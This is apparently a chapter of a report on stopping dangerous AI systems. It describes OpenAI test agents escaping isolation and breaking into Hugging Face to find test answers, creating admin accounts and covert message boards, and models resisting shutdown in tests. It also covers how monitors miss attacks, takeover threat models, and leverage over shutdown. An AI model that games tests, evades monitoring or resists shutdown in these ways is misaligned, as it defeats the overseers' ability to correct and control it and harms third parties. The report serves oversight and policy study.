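An incident in July 2026 tested how quickly people could notice and stop misbehaving agents. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

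| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own systems | 8 |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | 9 |
| 23 | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down the main family of models involved | 12 |
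| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 18 |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and several signals together pointed to an intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the weaknesses that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. This ended the intrusion into Hugging Face, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. But Hugging Face could not stop the agents, because they were running on somebody else's computers.

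Hugging Face used AI agents to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack code. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would have expected. Open weights make a dangerous model hard to recall, but here they also gave the defenders a model that no supplier could stop them from using.

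OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought down an internal server. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests. Those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

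Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving access rights. Staff soon stopped the running tests, though they had no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that they found the link on 20 July through files the agents had left on an outside service, which included credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the account on that outside service.

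In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six of the agents' processes, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file stores they had used for messages. Three days later, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main family of models and locked away its weights. OpenAI owned the servers and the weights, but staff did not find one little-used version until 29 July, ten days after the first alert.

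OpenAI has since adopted a faster procedure. A monitoring system reads each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out, and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company used lessons from the breach to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may not show how well the monitors would catch something new.

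People cannot switch off a system for doing something they have not noticed, and Anthropic's results suggest that monitors still miss a lot. The company designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on them ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight in all ten runs.

Thirty minutes may also be too long. If the events in Hugging Face's log were spread evenly over three days, about 120 occurred every half-hour. OpenAI told two members of Congress in a letter that it wants to automate shutdown for severe cases, but that people still make the decision (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). An automatic switch would act sooner, but it would also halt harmless work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

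### Why responders need to know who is attacking

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The difference matters because a commercial model's provider can turn it off.

Governments would face the same problem on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

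How the United States should respond to an AI attack depends on whether a government launched it. A threat of retaliation might deter a government, but it would not deter an agent that no government controls. If the agent was acting alone, the United States might need China's help to find copies on Chinese servers. If China had launched the attack, asking for that help would reveal what the Americans knew and give China time. Shutting down American data centres might be the right response to a rogue AI, but if a hostile state was behind the attack, the shutdown might be what it wanted.

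Many participants thought the United States lacked the means to respond to such an attack. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was behind it, because the agents had already spread so far. The exercise cannot confirm this, because its designers decided how far the agents would spread. Its evidence about attribution is stronger, because participants disagreed about what to do even though they all faced the same attack. Participants wanted quicker ways to analyse an attack, infrastructure that could withstand one, and a detailed plan written beforehand.

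### Why a system might resist being stopped

A system that was trying to keep running would be harder to stop than OpenAI's agents, which were trying to pass a test. It could have a reason to keep running without fearing death. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. It will deliver none after someone turns it off, so plans that prevent this serve its goal better. The same is true of almost any goal that a shutdown would interrupt. Researchers use the term *off-switch problem* for the challenge of building a capable machine that still lets people stop it.

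*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses mathematically whether a machine would let a person switch it off. In the model, the machine's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose a machine is about to book a holiday for its owner. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she still wants the trip, in which case booking is worth 10 to her. Otherwise, booking is worth −20. If the machine books at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits for her decision, she will allow a booking she wants and stop one she does not, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine therefore does better, by its own standard, if she can stop it.

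This result depends on how unsure the machine is and how often its owner chooses wrongly. If the owner chose wrongly a third of the time, waiting would be worth no more than acting at once. If the machine were 95 per cent sure that she wanted the trip, waiting would be better only if she chose wrongly less than about one time in ten. A machine that was certain would gain nothing by waiting. So a machine that could out-think people might have less reason to defer to them, because it would have fewer doubts and would notice more of their mistakes.

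The model also assumes that the machine cares what the person wants. If it doesn't, being uncertain about her wishes gives it no reason to consult her. Developers could instead train a system to accept shutdown whatever else it wants, but they would then need to know that the training had worked and would last. In tests, several leading models have acted to avoid being shut down, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*

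### Last resorts against a system that has spread

If a hostile system had copied itself around the world, people might consider much more drastic measures. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes that the AI threatens a catastrophe and can survive without human maintainers.

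One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. This would create a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*, which at its strongest could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small electronic parts connected to it. But buildings weaken the pulse: a windowless one with metal siding cuts it to about a tenth, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it.

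The harm is much more certain. The explosions could wreck power grids. People would lose the computers and communications they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and strike back. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable and says that if people knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power to those data centres.

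Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could no longer spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- **Stop the routing of traffic.** The largest network companies tell the rest of the internet which routes data can take. If they all withdrew those routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most are probably based abroad.
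- **Disable the address system.** Computers use it to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep the system going for a while, though most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- **Disconnect the equipment.** There are more than 1,500 sites where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important sites and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

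Any of these measures would harm hospitals, banks, emergency services and power companies as well as the AI. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI against the rogue system. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the computers the rogue system runs on and use up their processing power. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would cause less damage than the other options if they worked, but people might lose control of them too. Tight restrictions might make a hunter too weak to win, but without them it might become a second rogue AI. People would have an advantage because they could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

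Vermeer considers specialised AI the most likely of the three to work, though highly speculative, and concludes that none offers a reliable solution. He assumes an AI that has spread everywhere and needs no human maintainers, which makes this conclusion almost unavoidable. Such an AI is close to full independence in Mohseni's model, where people have hardly any leverage left. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, and he thinks countries that planned together before a crisis could have better options. His study supports acting before a system spreads, and it doesn't show that such early action would fail.

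### The price of stopping

Stopping a system also stops whatever relies on it, and an internet shutdown is an extreme case. Failures of ordinary software give some idea of the damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals depended on many of them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and put its losses at roughly $500 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

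In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare had five hours of downtime after a change to its settings, according to Unleash, which sells software for switching features off. Cloudflare responded by promising more kill switches, which let engineers turn off one faulty feature without taking down the whole service.

Neither case involved a dangerous AI system, and both were accidents, which cost more than a shutdown people have prepared for. But reliance on an AI system would affect the decision to stop it in the same way. Suppose an airline's managers fear that their scheduling system could cause $1 billion of damage if it runs for another day. If stopping it for that day would cost $100 million, they should stop it once they think the chance of damage is above 10 per cent. If the airline relied on it so heavily that stopping it would cost $500 million, they would wait until the chance was above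 50 per cent. A fallback would lower that threshold by reducing the cost of stopping.

OpenAI faced a much easier choice in July. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and the company's products stayed available throughout. Even so, OpenAI later paused some training and tightened security, and it reported significant costs and delays to its research.

### How shutdown does on the five questions

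Machines have reason to avoid being shut down if it would interrupt goals they are pursuing. In Mohseni's model, shutdown is an imposed cost. Because it stops a share of the system's output, that cost need not shrink as the system becomes more capable. The threat of shutdown weakens when the system moves to places people cannot reach.

Whether an AI system can avoid shutdown by moving to other hardware depends mostly on whether its weights have been copied outside its operator's control and whether enough chips are available elsewhere. Securing the weights therefore protects our ability to shut it down more than adding another off switch would.

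People already need AI's help to use shutdown well. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the attack, and OpenAI relies on AI to monitor its models. This is less risky if the monitor is separate from the system it watches, as GLM-5.2 was. Shutdown switches can also be vulnerable because most of them are software. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, the kind of access operators use to stop programs. Staff therefore need a way to disconnect machines by hand. The Indian Express (2026) also reports a concern that hackers could exploit a kill switch, and a hacker who controlled one could turn off a service that people depended on.

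The response to the July incident was slow, even though it was a fairly easy case. Staff could end individual processes within hours of finding them, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its agents were responsible. Most of the delay came from not knowing there was anything to stop. Better monitoring could shorten the delay a great deal, provided the monitored system does not learn to hide what it is doing.

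Willingness to shut a system down depends on who controls it. In July, Hugging Face had good reason to stop the agents but no way to shut them down. OpenAI could have done so, but didn't know it needed to. Once it knew, it acted against a research model that no customer used. A company would find it harder to withdraw its most profitable product on uncertain evidence, especially if rivals kept selling theirs. Some American lawmakers want to let officials order shutdowns, but those officials would still have to weigh a possible danger against the loss of a service that voters use every day.

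## Cutting the electricity

Cutting the electricity would stop an AI model on any chip, however capable it was and whether or not its developer agreed. The largest AI sites use so much power that nobody could easily hide or move them. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site of this size needs substations, high-voltage lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite pictures.

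*Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (2025), a draft law-review article, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that all American data centres together used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or about 20 gigawatts on average. That was 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, and the laboratory expected the share to reach between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that the Electric Power Research Institute thinks peak demand from AI alone could reach 50 gigawatts by 2030. That would supply 500 sites of 100 megawatts each, and officials could keep a list of that many.

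### The last of six steps

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American officials could stop an AI system by cutting the electricity. The study places this step last among six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
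|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system and cancel its access | The developer or cloud provider, voluntarily | The system has access that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The site's operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach the operator |
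| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet providers and other network operators | They miss a connection, or the legal power to compel them is doubtful |
| 6 | Cut the site off from the grid | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using machines abroad |

People would need the last step only if the others had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have compromised the developer's controls, or the people in charge might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures could happen together, since a hostile system would have reason to cause all of them.

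The main example is well short of a worldwide emergency. A mid-sized company licenses a developer's model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments. The developer cannot switch the agent off because the developer controls neither the adapted model nor the machines. But anyone can find out where the machines are, so cutting their power might work.

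Cutting the power is therefore most useful against systems of moderate ability. People can probably stop a weaker system at an earlier step. A stronger one might set itself up elsewhere before people could detect it and order the power cut, and according to the study, cutting the power would then be unlikely to work.

### What American law allows

Colgan and colleagues conclude that officials who needed to cut an AI system's power tomorrow could not "swiftly do so within the law". They identify five ways an order could fail, including difficulty finding the machines the agent runs on, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which laws apply and which institutions should act.

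Much of electricity law exists to keep the supply on. For over a century, American utilities have had a duty to serve all customers all the time, as The Registry, a property news site, explains in an article on data centres. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), the rules make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, or for the possibility that a computer acting by itself in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

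Federal officials have emergency powers over electricity, but they have lately used them to keep power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. In the summer of 2026, the Department of Energy also let grid operators tell large users, including data centres, to switch to their own generators during heat waves (Spotlight PA, 2026). Such an order takes a data centre off the grid but leaves its computers running.

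If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic way to compel them is through the courts. That could give an agent time to copy itself. Sending a one-terabyte file of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes, so even a same-day ruling would come too late to stop it. Officials would therefore want to cut the network before the power.

The study's conclusion is about what officials could do both quickly and lawfully. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. An engineer in a control room can open a large site's circuit breakers in seconds. The law still matters because the engineer may refuse an order that nobody had clear authority to give.

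State law may also allow more than the study's conclusion suggests. Many emergency statutes define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*. Many also let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations and commandeer private property. The institute, a libertarian think tank, wants states to narrow these powers before someone abuses them. It is uncertain whether a court would let a governor use them to disconnect a data centre.

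Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision. In November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants developers of large systems to show they can shut down their models. To enforce a shutdown by cutting the electricity, officials would still have to find the right building and shut off its generators.

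### What happens when the grid supply stops

A typical data centre has two layers of backup power. Batteries take over almost instantly and can usually power the computers for several minutes. Diesel generators normally start in well under a minute, and the site can then run for as long as it has fuel.

Data centres can disconnect from the grid quickly, as two accidents have shown in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of them. In one of them, in 2024, a power-line fault lasting milliseconds led 60 data centres to leave the grid at once, removing 1.5 gigawatts of demand. They did not switch back automatically and ran on their own generators for several hours, according to *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*, a report in the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

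The second accident was larger. On 22 July 2026 a high-voltage line failed in the town of Ashburn, and data centres again switched to backup power within seconds. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, said that demand fell by 3.8 gigawatts, the most in any such event in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Earlier reports had put the loss at just over 3 gigawatts, about 3 per cent of the power PJM was supplying. A spokesperson for Dominion Energy, the local utility, said that the company had not disconnected anyone and that the data centres' own control systems had made the switch (Energy News Beat, *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*).

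These accidents are strong evidence that a modern data centre can keep running when it loses grid power, but much weaker evidence of how long it could do so. The longest interruption lasted only hours, and nobody was trying to stop fuel from reaching the sites.

How long a data centre can run after its grid power is cut depends on how much fuel it stores and how many computers the operator keeps running. Suppose a 100-megawatt site stores 1.3 million litres of diesel. A large generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so at full power the site would burn about 27,000 litres an hour and run out after about two days. The operator could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of the computers.

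| Power the site keeps using | Diesel burned per hour | How long 1.3 million litres would last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 27,000 litres | 2 days |
| 20 megawatts | 5,400 litres | 10 days |
| 5 megawatts | 1,350 litres | 40 days |
| 1 megawatt | 270 litres | 200 days |

To keep running at full power for more than two days without the grid, the site would need a tanker carrying 34,000 litres of fuel every 75 minutes. Police could stop the tankers at the gate, but the site could still run at full power for those two days. That is a poor way to stop a system that can do serious harm in an afternoon.

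Entering the building would be faster than cutting the grid supply. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that disconnects the batteries and generators as well as the grid, so police who could get in would hardly need the electricity company's help. If they could not get in, cutting the grid supply would only leave the site running on its own fuel. Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop", and the arithmetic supports this for any site with a full tank. Sites without full backup are easier to stop. These may include some training sites, because a developer can pause training and resume it from a saved copy, and operators may decide that generators are not worth the cost.

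### Power from somewhere else

Companies increasingly build power plants for their data centres because the grid cannot supply them soon enough. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to help start up its first large site in Memphis. McKibben's *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* cites an estimate by the environmental group Urgewald that data centres and AI account for about 37 per cent of the gas-plant capacity that companies had proposed in the previous two years. Many of those plants will feed the public grid, where a utility can still disconnect the data centre. If the plant is on the data centre's own land, the site's owner controls the power supply.

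Even then, outsiders may control the fuel. Gas normally arrives by pipeline, and few sites store much of it because it is so bulky. Closing a valve could therefore stop gas turbines sooner than diesel generators would empty their tanks. In that case the gas supplier has the lever that the electricity company used to have. A nuclear reactor would be harder to stop this way because it can run for a year and a half or more between refuellings. All these plants also need people to maintain them, as long as machines cannot do it.

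The equipment for private power plants is another point of control. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid projects need many of the same scarce components as projects connected to the grid. In its scenarios, disruptions to the supply of key parts for grid-connected power would reduce the capacity available in 2030 by roughly 7 to 31 per cent, and disruptions to key parts for on-site batteries would reduce it by about 8 per cent. Such shortages would slow an AI system's move off the public grid but would have little effect on a plant already running.

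Small sites are a bigger weakness, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. The Registry compares the electricity use of one very large data centre to that of 80,000 American homes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, which can run a very large model, draws around 120 kilowatts, about as much as 100 homes. Many ordinary commercial buildings use more, so a utility would have no reason to notice the rack.

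Cutting the power to the large sites could still do a lot of damage to an AI system's plans. A hostile system might use 1,000 megawatts at ten large sites and another 10 megawatts at small sites nobody has found. Disconnecting the large sites and waiting for their fuel to run out would remove 99 per cent of its power. The loss would cripple the system if it were running millions of agents or doing large-scale research. It would matter much less if the system's plan were only to survive until people became less vigilant.

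Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where no utility could disconnect their solar panels. Google announced in 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, under the name Project Suncatcher. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so replacing a large site that uses one gigawatt would take about two and a half square kilometres of panels at 30 per cent efficiency. For now, people also control the rockets needed to launch an orbital data centre and the ground stations needed to communicate with it.

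### Rules for disconnecting large users

Grid operators have started to seek more control over data centres because they are worried about electricity shortages, not rogue AI. PJM expects a shortage from 2027 and proposed that large new users either secure extra power or accept being the first to lose supply in an emergency.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of that plan in October 2026, ruling that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore cannot single out data centres to lose power before homes and hospitals. Commissioner David Rosner thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power first, but that state regulators should make that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

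PJM did get a register of large electricity users, which opened on 12 October. Utilities must report any customer that uses a large amount of electricity at a single site. The register could help officials find a data centre quickly, but it does not show which models are running there. Quebec's public utility already requires customers who want a connection for blockchain work to declare that use. A similar rule for large AI models would make the register much more useful in an emergency.

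Texas has gone further than PJM in giving operators physical control. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, applies to users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after the end of that year. They must install equipment that lets their utility cut them off during a power shortage severe enough for the grid operator to order blackouts. The operator may also tell them to switch to their own generators. The law does not authorise anyone to disconnect a site because its AI is dangerous, but the equipment would already be in place if Texas later passed a law that did.

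Measures that protect households from shortages can weaken this lever. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that several grid operators sent FERC new proposals for large users in November 2026, and that some of the proposals include rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity. Such rules leave more electricity for everyone else, but companies that comply by building plants on their own sites also make their data centres less dependent on the grid. Congress has yet to work out how to regulate sites that generate their own power but stay connected to the grid, according to MacCarthy and Klaus in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*.

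### People need the same grid

A regional blackout would be a bad way to stop an AI system. Most homes, shops and traffic lights would lose power at once, while the data centre switched to its generators. Hospitals would switch to theirs too, and would then compete with the data centre for diesel. Officials would need to disconnect only the data centre. This would be fairly easy for a large site with its own substation, but a small one may share a power line with its neighbours, or a building with companies unrelated to AI.

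Disconnecting many large sites at once could also damage the grid. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, so when a large user suddenly disconnects, voltage and frequency can move out of their safe range. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) explains that this can damage equipment and make other users and power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which disturbs the grid further. During the accident of July 2026, lights flickered for about ten minutes as far away as Chicago, Boston and Miami, though there was no widespread blackout.

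If every American data centre had disconnected at once in 2023, average demand would have fallen by about 20 gigawatts, more than five times the drop in the Virginia accident. The drop would have been spread across several separate grids, so the effect on each is hard to predict. Operators could reduce the danger by disconnecting sites in stages while power stations lowered their output, but this would take longer and give the remaining sites some warning.

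An AI system could use the same weakness against people. Scientists at Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and elsewhere warned in a 2025 paper that sudden swings in AI's power use can damage grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. A hostile system that controlled enough machines might threaten to cause such swings if anyone tried to disconnect it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, is working towards mandatory standards for data centres. The grid operator PJM is considering a requirement that data centres stay connected through brief disturbances. Such rules would make accidents less likely, but a hostile system might ignore them unless the limits were built into equipment it could not control.

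### How strong the lever is

Electricity does best on the first of the five questions to ask about a lever, since machines cannot run without it. But a system that owned solar panels and could repair them would not depend on people for its electricity, so nobody could withhold it.

Electricity is also a poor chokepoint. The United States alone has about 3,000 electricity companies, and anyone with fuel and a generator can generate their own power. A company that expects one state to disconnect it can build in another state or abroad. People who want to keep this lever therefore have to monitor every large site, fuel supplies and the grid.

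People could cut the electricity without help from AI, because crews can open a breaker or close a valve by hand. This would be harder if AI ran the grid and nobody had practised operating it manually. Crews may still need AI to tell them which building to disconnect. For example, no electricity company could have traced the attack on Hugging Face sooner than OpenAI did.

If investigators took three days to find the site, a court took two more to issue an order and the fuel lasted another two, the machines would run for a week after people first noticed the problem. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes AI systems hard to stop, suggests that faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres may be only "a minor palliative" if systems gain abilities very rapidly. If a system gains them more slowly, as Colgan and colleagues envisage, an order agreed in advance and access to the building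 could cut the delay from a week to hours.

Whether anyone would give the order is the hardest of the five to predict. An electricity company that disconnected a large customer by mistake would lose the revenue and might have to pay for the damage. A governor would have to explain why a hospital's records had gone offline with the AI. Officials would find the decision easier if they knew beforehand what else ran at each site and whether it had a fallback. They might also find it too easy to disconnect a political opponent's data centre, since few people outside it could check whether the AI inside was dangerous.

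## Control of chips and computing power

People who control the supply of chips can act earlier than those who control a data centre's electricity. A developer who cannot get enough chips cannot train a large model anywhere, however much electricity is available, whereas a data centre that loses power can start again when the power returns.

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China in order to stay ahead. Similar controls could also stop anyone from building a system that people could not control, or limit how many copies of such a system could run.

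### Why chips are easier to control than code

Developers build AI models from computing power, data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns from data). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of the three to govern. Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to contain once somebody has published or stolen it. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

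Chips are different in four ways. Large collections of them are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling and a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. And very few companies can make them.

A satellite picture of a data centre does not show which models run there. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres were in the largest class, above 100 megawatts, in 2023, but most large sites did ordinary computing rather than AI. Some dangerous models may also be small. For example, a specialised system for designing viruses might need so little compute that controls on large sites would never affect it.

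### From lithography machines to data centres

Lithography machines use light to print the pattern of an AI chip on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which Nvidia and others design. A handful of other firms supply the fast memory that goes beside each processor. The finished chips go into servers, mostly in large data centres.

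| Link | Main companies | Who could order a stop | Effect of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | The Netherlands, or the United States through its controls on American technology | Nobody could equip a new factory for the most advanced chips |
| Chip factories | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Taiwan or South Korea | New chips would run out within months |
| Chip design and sales | Nvidia | The United States | Buyers would have to find another designer |
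| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The country where the site stands | Chips already in use would stop |

These companies are in a stronger position than the three ore-producing countries in the earlier bargaining example, which could undercut one another. ASML and TSMC supply different things, and a chip needs both, so either company could stop production alone. But the concentration may not last. The market shares that Sastry and colleagues report, such as more than 90 per cent for Nvidia in data-centre graphics chips, date from 2020 to 2023. Some analysts also think manufacturers could make high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though much less efficiently.

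Stopping the supply of new chips would leave existing chips in use, and these can work for years. But it would still greatly limit total computing power, which is growing fast. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. Under that forecast, stopping production at the start of the two years would leave developers with about a tenth of the compute they would otherwise have at the end. The paper suggests that a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. The length of the delay would depend heavily on how quickly researchers learn to do more with the same chips.

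Controls on repairs would affect chip factories that already have their machines. A bill before the US Congress, the Match Act, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the servicing, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to an annual defence law, but Congress had not yet passed it.

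### Which controls exist in late 2026

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades dozens of measures by how ready the technology is. A high grade means there is no technical obstacle, a medium grade means the measure needs significant work, and a low grade means there is no working prototype. The grades date from 2025.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
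|---|---|---|
| Track chips from the factory to the buyer | High | Export rules require some checks on buyers, but no international register exists |
| Make chips report where they are | Low | Nvidia has a tool covering more than 100,000 chips, and Congress is considering a legal requirement |
| Inspect data centres | High | American officials and Nvidia check some exported chips, but no treaty provides for inspections |
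| Define a limit on compute for training | High | Proposal |
| Build limits on use into the chips | Low | Proposal |
| Restrict powerful consumer chips | Low | Proposal |
| Close chip factories and let other states verify it | High | Proposal |

A high grade doesn't measure political feasibility. A limit on training is easy to write, but enforcing it would take inspectors, records and countries willing to let the inspectors in.

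The location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is software that a data centre's operator installs. When it first came out, operators could decline to use it. In late November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at non-American *neoclouds*, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia has not said what would happen to a neocloud that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool can show that a chip is somewhere it should not be but cannot turn the chip off, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia left out that ability to answer fears of a hidden kill switch.

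A tougher kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip that should be in Malaysia takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

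A government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals the full power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

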